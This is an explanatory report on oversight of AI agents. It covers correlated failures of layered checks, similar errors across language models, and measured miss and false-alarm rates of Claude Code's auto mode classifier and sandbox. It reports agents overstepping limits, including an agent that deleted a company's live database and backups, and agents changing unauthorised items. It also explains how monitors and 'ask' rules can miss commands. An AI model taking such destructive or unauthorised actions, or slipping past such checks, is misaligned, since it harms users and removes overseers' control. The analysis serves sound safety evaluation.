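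If experts do have separate information, it might be better to give them a separate part of the task than to have them review the whole answer. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis divided the work this way, and their average gain could have been due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, results were significantly better where people and AI split the work. This also favors dividing the task, although it is only an association.

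### Judging before seeing the advice

A simpler change is to hide the AI's answer until the expert has recorded her own. This is meant to prevent *anchoring*, in which the first answer a person sees pulls her judgement towards it.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. One group saw the AI's diagnosis first. The other wrote down an answer, then saw the AI's and could revise. In both groups, the AI also compared the two opinions and criticised each. The study used the same written cases and scoring as the 2024 trial in which physicians gained almost nothing from a language model.

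Both groups did better than physicians using conventional resources, who scored 75%. Those who judged first scored 82%, and those who saw the AI first scored 85%. The trial was too small to distinguish between these two scores. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI alone averaged 87%.

This experiment measured how to get the most out of good advice. The researchers didn't plant any errors, so the experiment can't show whether judging first protects better or worse against bad advice. When the AI is considerably better than the physicians, anything that makes them follow it more closely will raise their scores. The same tendency would lower their scores in a trial where the AI was wrong half the time.

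Having physicians judge first did make the AI's influence visible. After they saw its answer, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. A hospital that recorded only final answers would not know about either change.

The AI's diagnoses also unexpectedly overlapped more with the physician's when the physician went first. Physicians who went first pasted their answers into the system, which was then supposed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, and 3% of the time when the AI did. Everett and colleagues interpret this as the model anchoring on the physician. A doctor who sees her own opinion repeated may take it as confirmation, so such software should produce its answer before it receives hers.

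Judging first took about 12 minutes per case instead of ten and a half. These figures leave out six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions. A hospital might accept the extra time for a difficult diagnosis, but the shop's clerk would have time to judge first only on the refunds where a mistake would cost the most.

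## How much protection does a second check add?

When a physician and a language model diagnose the same case separately, each can catch errors the other misses. The protection this adds depends on how often both miss the same error. Estimating that by multiplying their individual miss rates usually makes the pair seem safer than it is.

### Why two checks catch less than expected

Suppose the shop now lets its agent change orders and addresses as well as issue refunds. In a month the agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 would do harm. A check that catches 80% of the harmful actions misses 20. A second check with the same catch rate would leave 4 if the two checks' errors are independent, meaning that the second check is no more likely to miss a harmful action the first check missed than one the first check caught.

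In practice, some harmful actions are easier to spot than others. Suppose each check catches 95% of an easy half and 65% of a hard half, which is still 80% overall. The first check again leaves 20, but 17 or 18 of them are hard ones, so the second catches only 69% of what reaches it. About 6 harmful actions get past both:

50 × 0.05² + 50 × 0.35² = 6.25

A third check of the same kind would leave about 2, whereas independence predicts fewer than 1.

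Two checks have *correlated failures* when they miss the same cases more often than they would if their errors were independent. This can happen when the same actions are hard for both checks to catch, even if neither check copies the other. In the extreme case, out of 100 actions that should be stopped, both checks catch the same 80 obvious ones and miss the same 20 subtle ones. Each check has a catch rate of 80%, and the second adds nothing. A manager who knows just the two catch rates can tell only that between 0 and 20 of the 100 will get through.

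### What a further check costs

If a reviewer corrects 80 of the shop's 100 errors but wrongly changes 1% of its 9,900 good actions, she adds 99 new errors and the total rises from 100 to 119.

The first reviewer may still be worth having if, leaving aside her pay, a harmful action costs at least 1.24 times as much as a spoiled good one (99 ÷ 80). If each spoiled action costs the shop $20 in apologies and lost trade, that threshold is about $25. A second reviewer stops only about 14 more harmful actions but spoils almost as many good ones as the first, so the threshold rises to about $140. For a third, it is about $470. The shop might want all three reviewers to check before its agent deletes customer accounts, but none to check a $15 refund.

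These figures assume that any one reviewer can stop an action. The shop could instead require two out of three to object:

| Arrangement | Harmful actions missed | Good actions spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20 | 99 |
| Two, either can stop an action | 6 | 197 |
| Three, any can stop an action | 2 | 294 |
| Three, majority decides | 14 | 3 |

On these numbers, a majority vote of three reviewers does better than one reviewer in both columns, but it takes three times the labour. The last column also assumes that the reviewers raise false alarms independently. If they all objected to the same 99 good actions, every row of that column would show 99.

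### The general formula

For any two checks that judge cases separately,

chance that both miss = m₁ × m₂ + covariance

where m₁ and m₂ are their average miss rates. The covariance measures how far their chances of missing rise and fall together from case to case. In the example, each check's miss rate is 0.05 on easy actions and 0.35 on hard ones, so it is always 0.15 away from the average of 0.2, and in the same direction for both checks. The covariance is 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. Adding the product of the averages, 0.04, gives 0.0625, or 6.25 of the 100 harmful actions.

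The formula comes from research on redundant software. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program without communicating, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Engineers hoped that programs written this way would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that they do so only if every input is equally difficult.

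If a fraction θ of all the programs that people might write would fail on a given input, two programs picked at random both fail on it with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, this probability equals the square of the average θ plus the variance of θ. Unless θ is the same for every input, the variance is positive, and the two programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. When one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other is more likely to fail too.

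A second check can add much less protection than multiplying the failure rates suggests. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which every program handles the input that makes up 99% of use, and failures come only from four rare inputs. The average program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together 0.0034% of the time. In the example they do so 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often, so the second program removes only about a third of the failures.

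Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) extended the theory to programs written by different methods. Different methods may make different inputs hard. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be smaller and even negative. The table below pairs the shop's first check, which catches 95% of easy harmful actions and 65% of hard ones, with various second checks.

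| Second check catches | Overall catch rate | Harmful actions left |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of easy, 65% of hard | 80% | 6.25 |
| 80% of each | 80% | 4 |
| 65% of easy, 95% of hard | 80% | 1.75 |
| 50% of easy, 90% of hard | 70% | 3 |
| 30% of easy, 70% of hard | 50% | 7 |

The fourth partner is worse than the first on its own but better in the pair, because it catches what the other check misses. The fifth also has different strengths, but it is so weak that the shop would do better with a second copy of its first check. Littlewood and colleagues warn that either can happen. They saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, and concluded that engineers must measure the dependence between versions.

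### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* is the best-known test of the independence assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, where it ran on a million more.

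Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs had failed independently, a figure calculated from their published individual failure rates. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared faults were gaps in reasoning. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second possibility. Similar training doesn't seem to explain the overlap, since each shared fault that the researchers first analysed appeared in programs from both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer's program contained several of these faults.

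Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also suggested that compilers and testing remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. The errors left in a well-tested AI agent may be hard to catch for the same reason.

Redundancy still helped. According to Littlewood and colleagues, when the researchers combined the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average trio was about ten times more reliable than the average single program. But some trios were worse than some single programs, so the average doesn't show how reliable any particular trio is.

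The students' programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines) and all addressed the same problem. Advocates of N-version programming attacked the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to them. But in every controlled experiment that Littlewood and colleagues knew of, multiple versions were on average more reliable than single ones.

Keeping teams apart can make some mistakes harder to find. Airbus used diverse software in the A320's flight controls, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps them find mistakes in the requirements. An organization that keeps its reviewers away from the people who configure the agent might lose a similar benefit.

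### What people added to an automated check

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers allows the same calculation for people and software, because an automated classifier judged the same dangerous commands. Anthropic published enough counts to fill in every combination:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 6 of the 116 it allowed (5.2%). If they had refused the allowed commands at their overall rate of 13.6%, they would have caught about 16. Both checks missed 110 commands, compared with about 100 if their errors had been independent. In the formula, the product of the miss rates is 9.5% and the covariance adds 0.9 percentage points. These are calculations from the published counts, and Anthropic doesn't report this analysis.

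Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The gain is small partly because their errors overlapped and partly because the testers caught so few commands. Even if the errors had been independent, the total would have reached only 90.5%.

If the 1,053 commands were all separate cases, chance alone would produce a gap this wide (14.6% versus 5.2%) less than 1% of the time. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If it used only a few, the classifier probably gave the same verdict on most repeats, and its 116 misses might come from two or three commands that testers also happened to find unremarkable. In that case, the overlap might be quite different with other commands.

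The simplest explanation for the overlap, following Eckhardt and Lee's theory, is that some commands looked harmless to both the testers and the classifier. Another is that some commands were harmless in the test environment, so both were right to let them through. That would explain the whole gap only if about 75 of the 110 were mislabelled, which seems too many for commands that Anthropic calls clearly dangerous. Fatigue is a less likely cause. The testers caught less as sessions went on, but the classifier's block rate stayed flat, so there is no reason to expect their misses to coincide late in a session.

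### Whether different models make different mistakes

A second model is a cheaper check than a second person. Cheap models have also revived interest in N-version programming, an older method of writing several versions of a program from one specification. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started to generate many versions now that language models have cut the cost of writing each one.

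Running the same model again removes some scattered errors, as the earlier majority-vote example showed, but repeats the consistent ones. An obvious remedy is to use a model from another company. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how different such models are, using the answers of 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another.

On the smaller leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, pairs of models that both missed a question picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the larger one, the figure was 42%, compared with 13%. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed.

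The 60% figure is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both err, not how often both err. It matters to someone who compares two models' answers and treats disagreement as a warning. The comparison exposes a double error only when the wrong answers differ, so at 60% agreement it exposes 40% of double errors instead of 67%. If a check only approves or blocks, the one way to miss a harmful action is to approve it, so the relevant figure is how often both models approve a harmful action.

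Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from a measure of that second kind:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each 90% accurate would agree 82% of the time if their errors were independent (0.9² + 0.1²). If they agree 91% of the time, their error consistency is 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of questions instead of 1%. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probability each model gave to each option.

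On their measure, the mistakes of 130 models became more similar as the models became more capable, even though the researchers compared only models from different developers. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their wrong answers. It is less clear how much switching suppliers helps. On the larger leaderboard, pairs from the same company agreed on errors about 7 percentage points more often, other things being equal. On the smaller one, the difference was about 2 points, which was less than the effect of a model's accuracy.

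Models also tend to judge similar models leniently. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it counted shared mistakes as correct, and underrated more accurate ones. An automated reviewer weaker than the shop's agent might therefore approve errors it would have made itself and object to some of the agent's better decisions.

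Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, and the models are older than those in use in late 2026. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and found that the models departed from human ratings in similar ways. But some of that similarity would appear even among independent models, because an unusual human rating makes every model appear wrong in the same direction. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more alike on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend, but they don't know what does. Approving or blocking an action may also be easier than answering an exam question. The studies give good reason not to assume that two models fail independently, but they don't measure the covariance for any particular pair reviewing an agent's actions.

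### Slices with holes

James Reason's *Swiss cheese model* is a well-known account of layered checks. In *Human error*, Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of cheese with holes that open, close and move. A hole in one slice usually does no damage because the next slice covers it, but an accident happens when the holes momentarily line up.

Reason traced the holes to two sources. *Active failures* are the slips, lapses, mistakes and rule violations of people in direct contact with the system. *Latent conditions* are weaknesses that designers and managers build in, such as understaffing or an unworkable procedure, and they can go unnoticed for years.

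Latent conditions matter most for correlated failure because one of them can make several checks fail at once. Suppose the shop's policy page wrongly gives customers 60 days to return goods instead of 30. The agent and the automated reviewer both read that page, and the clerk trained from it, so all three will approve a refund on day 45. A fourth check that relied on the same page would too. The shop would gain more from a check that uses another source, such as the supplier's contract.

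The Swiss cheese model, which pictures each check as a slice with holes, gives no way to estimate how often all the checks will miss the same error. It also leaves out the good actions that each check stops by mistake, so it suggests that adding checks always makes a system safer. And it assumes that a check works as well as before when another is added after it, but people may become less careful when they know someone else will check their work.

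### When each guard relies on the other

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the United States to put more guards on its nuclear plants. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warned that this could backfire, in three ways:

- *Common-mode error*: an addition meant as a backup creates a way for the whole system to fail. An extra guard, for example, is one more insider who might help a thief.
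- *Social shirking*: each guard relaxes because somebody else is on duty.
- *Overcompensation*: the organisation feels safer and takes bigger risks.

Shirking has to be fairly severe before two checks become worse than one. If the shop's two checks had independent errors, each would have to fall from catching 80% of harmful actions to about 55% before the two together missed more than the 20 that a single check misses at 80%. With the easy and hard actions described earlier, a fall to about 64% would be enough if the miss rates on both kinds rose by the same proportion. A smaller fall reduces the second check's benefit but doesn't eliminate it.

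A second check can lead to overcompensation, where people feel safer and take risks that increase their losses, even if the reviewers work just as well as before. Suppose a shop has one check and limits each refund to $200. If the check misses 20 bad refunds, the shop loses at most $4,000. If a second check reduces the misses to 6, but the owner feels safe enough to raise the limit to $1,000, the shop could lose $6,000.

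How often redundancy backfires in practice is uncertain. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with more and more guards and found support for two of the three ways Sagan says redundancy can backfire, including common-mode error. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, and real guards may behave differently. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied that Sagan's arguments show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, and don't rule out a substantial benefit from more guards. Bunn notes that Sagan acknowledges this.

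Even if nobody shirks, a second person reviewing an AI's actions will probably also catch a smaller share of the harmful ones than the first, because people tend to miss more when targets are rarer. The first check removes most of the harmful actions, so about one in 500 of the actions the second reviewer sees is harmful, instead of one in 100.

There is little direct evidence on how people review an agent's actions after a model has screened them. In Yan's experiment, participants who reviewed requests after a model's screening approved a slightly larger share of the overreach they were asked about than participants who saw every action, but the two groups judged different requests. The screened group may have trusted the model to catch the rest, or the model may have left them the harder cases. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to give two groups identical requests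 and tell only one that a model had already checked them.

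## What do automated guardrails catch, and what do they miss?

The shop can use two kinds of automated guardrail. A fixed limit, such as the $200 cap on refunds, applies the same rule every time and works without anyone having to recognise a bad refund. A probabilistic check, such as a second model that reads each refund before the money goes out, has to distinguish bad refunds from good ones, so it has a catch rate and a false alarm rate, as the clerk does.

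### Limits that work without recognising the error

Besides spending caps, fixed limits include permissions, isolated environments and lists of forbidden actions. Claude Code offers all three. According to Anthropic's documentation, its deny rules block matching actions in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts. No standing permission can approve deleting some critical folders.

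The isolated environment is a sandbox for shell commands, the typed instructions an agent uses for much of its work. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that the user lists the files and internet domains that commands can reach, and the operating system enforces the list on every command and any program it starts. If the agent misunderstands a request and tries to delete a folder that isn't on the list, the deletion fails, even though the sandbox doesn't check whether a command is a mistake.

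A fixed limit covers only the harms its designer foresaw. Anthropic warns that a sandbox has to restrict both files and network connections, because restricting only one leaves a gap. Claude Code's sandbox also restricts only shell commands, so Anthropic considers it insufficient on its own for unattended runs. According to IT guidance from the University of Vermont, Claude Code's built-in tool for reading files is outside the sandbox. The shop's cap could have a similar gap. If it applies only to card refunds and the shop later lets the agent issue store credit, nothing limits the credit.

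Someone also has to put the limit in the right place. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that year at PocketOS, which supplied software that car-rental businesses relied on. An agent was reportedly working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used to test changes, when it deleted the company's live database and the backups. The user meant the agent to stay in staging, but nothing in the instruction enforced that. A login that worked only in staging would probably have prevented the loss, however badly the agent misunderstood the instruction.

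Fixed limits also raise false alarms. A $200 cap on refunds, for example, blocks a legitimate refund of $350. Apart from limiting losses, their main advantage is that they are easy to test. An engineer can check whether the cap works by trying a single $201 refund, but she would need a large collection of bad refunds to measure how often a model reviewing them catches them.

### How auto mode decides

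Auto mode, the automated reviewer that Anthropic made the default in Claude Code in August 2026, combines fixed rules with a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block an action. Anthropic's engineering account and its later documentation describe these steps:

1. Fixed rules come first. A deny rule blocks the action, and an "ask" rule sends it to the user.
2. Actions that only read or search go ahead. So do edits to files in the project folder, which the user can review afterwards through version control.
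3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and requests to outside services. The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the actions the agent has proposed. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the output of earlier actions.
4. A quick first pass gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it objects, a second pass reasons through the case and makes the decision.
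5. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode hands control back and the user approves actions by hand. If no user is present, the run ends.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that persuasive excuses can't influence its decisions, and withholds tool output so that hostile text on a web page can't reach it. But without this context, if the agent proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

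The default rules block actions that destroy data, send it outside, weaken security, or change shared systems without review. A user's explicit request overrides most of them. In Anthropic's documentation, asking the agent to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise it to overwrite the project's shared history, but asking for that exact operation does.

By August, Anthropic had added "hard denies" for actions the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks, such as sending secrets outside. The hard denies are written in ordinary English, and the classifier still has to recognise that an action falls under one, so enforcement remains probabilistic. For anything that must never run, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which takes effect before the classifier. Users can accidentally remove the built-in hard deny against sending data outside if they write a new list and forget to include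 the defaults.

### Results that don't combine into one rate

Anthropic published the classifier's first results in March 2026. It measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions proposed by its employees' agents, and the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It measured misses on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier allowed 17% of them, or about nine. The classifier also allowed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to exfiltrate data.

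The first two figures come from separate sets because dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the larger sample would contain about one. The smaller set has only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It also leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, because Anthropic included only those that an employee refused or somebody flagged later. If the classifier tends to overlook the same things as people, the 17% miss rate is too low.

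In the March figures, the first pass alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 dangerous actions, but it raised false alarms on 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second pass cut the false alarm rate to about a twentieth of that and also let through roughly another tenth of the dangerous actions.

In the August test, the classifier missed 11% of the planted commands. It may have done better than in March because the experimenters chose commands that were clearly dangerous, or because Anthropic had improved it in the meantime. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with artificial examples, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Averaging the miss rates of 17%, 11% and 7% would combine results from different versions of the classifier and different kinds of danger.

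The third headline figure covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged for review, so it isn't a miss rate. Anthropic drew these sessions from May and June 2026, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval.

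These users chose their own mode instead of being randomly assigned one. Those who chose auto mode may have been more experienced or working on safer projects. They may also have left the agent alone for longer on riskier work, in which case the comparison understates auto mode's benefit.

The published shares also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode produced ten seriously harmful sessions, but the systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, many of the latter for trivial reasons. The shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, as published, with no difference in harm. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions each mode had or how many of them it flagged. The result is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence than the experiment with testers, in which people and the classifier judged the same commands.

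### An independent test on ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. The requests were to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. Their wording ranged from precise to vague, and the right target was among similar ones that the agent was supposed to leave alone. For example, one request was "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", and the queue also held jobs for other tickets and other people. For each request, the researchers specified in advance which items the user had authorised the agent to change.

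The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected an item the user hadn't authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, or 81%. Of those 115, 51 were of a type that auto mode exempts from review, so the classifier could not block them. The classifier reviewed the other 91 unauthorised actions and allowed 64 of them, or 70%.

| Test | What counts as a miss | Cases | Missed |
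|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | Allowing a real action that an employee refused or somebody later flagged | 52 | 17% |
| Anthropic, August | Allowing a planted, clearly dangerous command | 1,053 | 11% |
| Ji and colleagues, whole system | Allowing any change to an unauthorised item | 142 | 81% |
| Ji and colleagues, classifier only | The same, for actions the classifier reviewed | 91 | 70% |

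Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between 81% and 17% to the difference in workload and say it doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure. That is fair, but their workload is still relevant to auto mode's purpose. Anthropic says, for example, that auto mode should stop an agent from picking the job with the most similar name when a user says "cancel my job."

The false alarms are as troubling as the misses. According to the published counts, auto mode blocked 19% of the unauthorised actions and 20% of the authorised ones, so across the whole test a block was no evidence that an action was unauthorised. Auto mode reliably distinguished the two in only one of the four tasks, cancelling jobs, where it blocked 15 of 32 unauthorised actions and 6 of 57 authorised ones.

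The study has limits. The researchers ran each request once, with one model as the agent, and another model decided which actions were unauthorised. A human checker agreed with that model in 44 of 50 cases. When auto mode blocked a legitimate command to restart several services, the agent tended to try restarting them one at a time, which inflated the number of false alarms. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since April, and an outside group would have to repeat the test to find out how much that has helped.

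### When the classifier lacks the information

Like a person reading a permission prompt, a classifier may see only the command, and making the classifier stricter doesn't reveal what the command will do. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 pairs of tasks to isolate this problem. The request and the command were identical within each pair, but the command started a destructive program in one task and a harmless program in the other.

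Under auto mode, 62.7% of the destructive tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% when the agent ran with no approval step. On a broader set of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% without an approval step. These figures aren't miss rates, because a task also counts as safe if the agent never tries anything harmful. They also don't describe the product Anthropic sells, because the team ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier and a model from another company as the agent.

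The team then tried a more cautious reviewer, a model that read the whole conversation. It reduced harm to 17.6% but also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. The team got better results by first running each command in an isolated container with no network access and giving the reviewer a short report of what had changed. With that report, harm fell to 7.8% and false alarms to 1%. If the reviewer objected, the system restored the project to its earlier state.

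This arrangement uses a fixed limit to improve a probabilistic check, since the isolation makes it safe to run the command before anyone has judged it. It works better for changes to files, such as the shop's customer records, than for actions that reach the outside world, such as a payment, which the shop couldn't take back after a trial run. The margin may be smaller elsewhere, because Wu, Chen and colleagues designed both the method and the paired tasks, and each system attempted each task only once.

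### When most alarms are false

A false alarm rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but it applies to a very large number of harmless actions. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is harmful, an invented figure, and that the classifier performs as it did in March. Out of a million actions:

| | Flagged | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful actions | 83 | 17 |
| 999,900 harmless actions | about 4,000 | about 995,900 |

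Only 83 of roughly 4,083 flags are real, or about 2%. In general,

share of flags that are real = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

where b, c and f are the base rate, catch rate and false alarm rate, as before. The base rate has an enormous effect. With the same classifier, 17% of flags would be real if one action in 1,000 were harmful, and 68% if one in 100 were. In the ambiguous test, where more than half of the actions were unauthorised, 27 of the 49 blocks (55%) were correct, even though the classifier had both a far lower catch rate and a far higher false alarm rate than in March.

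Base rates do vary this much with the work. *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, the follow-up to the ambiguous test, gave five combinations of agent and model vague requests to manage software systems, with nobody approving their actions. They changed the wrong thing or went too far in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted.

Suppose a person reviews the 4,083 flags and can release any action she thinks is harmless. This is far less work than reviewing a million actions, but she is in the same position as the shop's original clerk, because only 2% of the actions she sees are harmful. If she recognises 75% of the harmful ones, she keeps 62 blocked and releases 21. The classifier alone would have stopped all 83, so her review lowers the system's catch rate from 83% to 62%. If she did no better than Anthropic's testers, the catch rate would be about 11%.

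She can't make up for this elsewhere, because the 17 harmful actions that the classifier allowed never reach her. A person who reviews only flags can correct false alarms but not misses. She also has a strong incentive to stop reading the flagged actions, since she would be right 98% of the time if she released them all.

Auto mode avoids most of this by returning the block to the agent instead of the user. After a false alarm, the agent usually needs just one more attempt. The rule about handing back control also filters out isolated false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, three harmless actions in a row would all be blocked by chance about once in 16 million tries, so a session that reaches the limit probably has a persistent cause. The agent may be continuing to try something dangerous, but Anthropic says that repeated blocks for the same destination usually mean the classifier is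 missing context. For example, it treats a company's own cloud storage as external by default.

The number of blocks doesn't show how many dangerous actions a guardrail caught, because some blocks may be false alarms. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, included a block, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But at a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block, so Gusto could see the same figure even if no dangerous actions had occurred.

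### Whether to replace routine approval

The main argument for letting a classifier take over routine approval is that Anthropic's testers had a catch rate of only 13.6%. Auto mode also adds a guardrail for the many users who had switched the permission checks off.

Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every request. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, its announcement of the feature, Anthropic warned that risky actions may get through when the user's intent is ambiguous or the agent has too little information about its surroundings, and recommended isolated environments. When it made auto mode the default, Anthropic still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

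The ambiguous test supports that advice. Auto mode missed 88% of the unauthorised actions when requests concerned low-impact targets and 75% when they concerned high-impact ones, such as live services. Its false alarm rate rose from 9% to 35%. On high-impact targets, it mostly blocked more actions without getting much better at telling which ones it should block.

But the advice depends on people reviewing high-stakes changes well, and none of these tests shows that they do. A permission prompt is no easier to judge when the database is live. Manual review is likely to help only if there are few requests and each shows what the action will do. Claude Code users can keep requests few by running auto mode with "ask" rules, which force a prompt for chosen actions. However, these rules match the opening words of a command, and Anthropic warns that an equivalent command that begins differently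 won't trigger them. For a firmer check, it recommends a script that inspects the command's full text.

On this evidence, it is reasonable to replace approvals that hardly anyone reads with automated guardrails when a team can limit or undo the damage. This covers most of the shop's refunds, because the cap limits each loss even if the classifier misses it. It doesn't cover deleting customer accounts, where the shop would need a person to check the accounts in addition to running a classifier on the command.

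## Which decisions should go to a person?

The shop needs a person to check account deletions, but it can probably let its agent pay a $15 refund without review. Most decisions fall between those two. The shop can decide which of them need review by comparing the losses a review would prevent with what the review would cost.

### What a review has to earn

A review saves money only when the agent has made an error and the reviewer catches it. It costs her time on every case, plus the harm she does when she overrides a decision that was right. A review therefore pays when

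b × c × L > k + (1 − b) × s × H

where b is the chance that the agent's decision is wrong, c the catch rate, L the loss from an error, k the cost of one review, s the share of right decisions she spoils, and H the cost of spoiling one.

Suppose the agent also orders stock. It gets 0.5% of orders wrong, and each wrong order loses the shop $10,000. A review costs $5 of the reviewer's time, and she blocks 0.2% of good orders, losing $1,000 in sales each time. Reviewing an order then costs about $7 on average, $5 for her time and $2 in lost sales.

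If she catches 60% of the bad orders, roughly as people did in Yan's experiment when supervising was their only task, she saves the shop 0.005 × 0.6 × $10,000 = $30 an order. If she catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, she saves it $6.80, and the shop loses about 19 cents each time it asks her. The shop breaks even if she catches 14%.

The shop can look up her wage and estimate the loss from past orders. The catch rate is the figure it is most likely to guess, and that rate differed by a factor of more than four between the two experiments.

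By the same rule, the clerk shouldn't check refunds if each review costs $5. If 2% of refunds are wrong, she catches 75% of the errors and refunds are capped at $200, she saves at most $3 per refund on average. At $30 an hour, a $5 review takes ten minutes. If she needs only two minutes, the review costs $1 and is worth doing.

### Letting the model pick the cases

The shop can do better than reviewing everything or nothing if it finds the cases where an error is more likely. In *selective prediction*, a system decides the cases it is confident about and abstains on the rest. A stricter confidence threshold usually means fewer errors among the cases the system decides, but more work for people.

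An AI agent's low confidence alone is a poor reason to hand a case to a person, because the person may do even worse. Suppose the agent gets 90% of refunds with faded receipts right and a clerk gets 85%, while on gift card refunds the agent gets 95% right and the clerk 99%. With 100 refunds of each kind, the agent alone makes 15 errors. The total rises to 20 if the clerk handles the faded receipts, where the agent is less sure, but falls to 11 if she handles the gift cards instead.

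*Learning to defer* addresses this by taking account of who will receive a deferred case. *Deferral* means passing a case from the model to a person under a stated rule. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) credit the approach to two papers, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel's *Predict Responsibly* (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). In both, the model either makes a prediction or leaves the case to a later decision-maker.

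To use this approach, the shop needs to know how well both the clerk and the agent handle each kind of refund. Few organisations keep such records, and a clerk's performance changes with her workload and how often she sees errors.

### Why ranking matters more than calibration

An agent's stated confidence can help decide which cases go to a person even if the percentages are wrong, provided it tends to be lower when the agent is mistaken. This use depends more on discrimination than on calibration, as defined earlier.

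Suppose an agent makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions, each of which would cost $500. It reports 60% confidence in 100 decisions and 70% in the other 900. Both figures are far too low, but 15 of the 20 errors are among the 100 decisions with 60% confidence. With the same reviewer as before, at a 60% catch rate, the rule gives:

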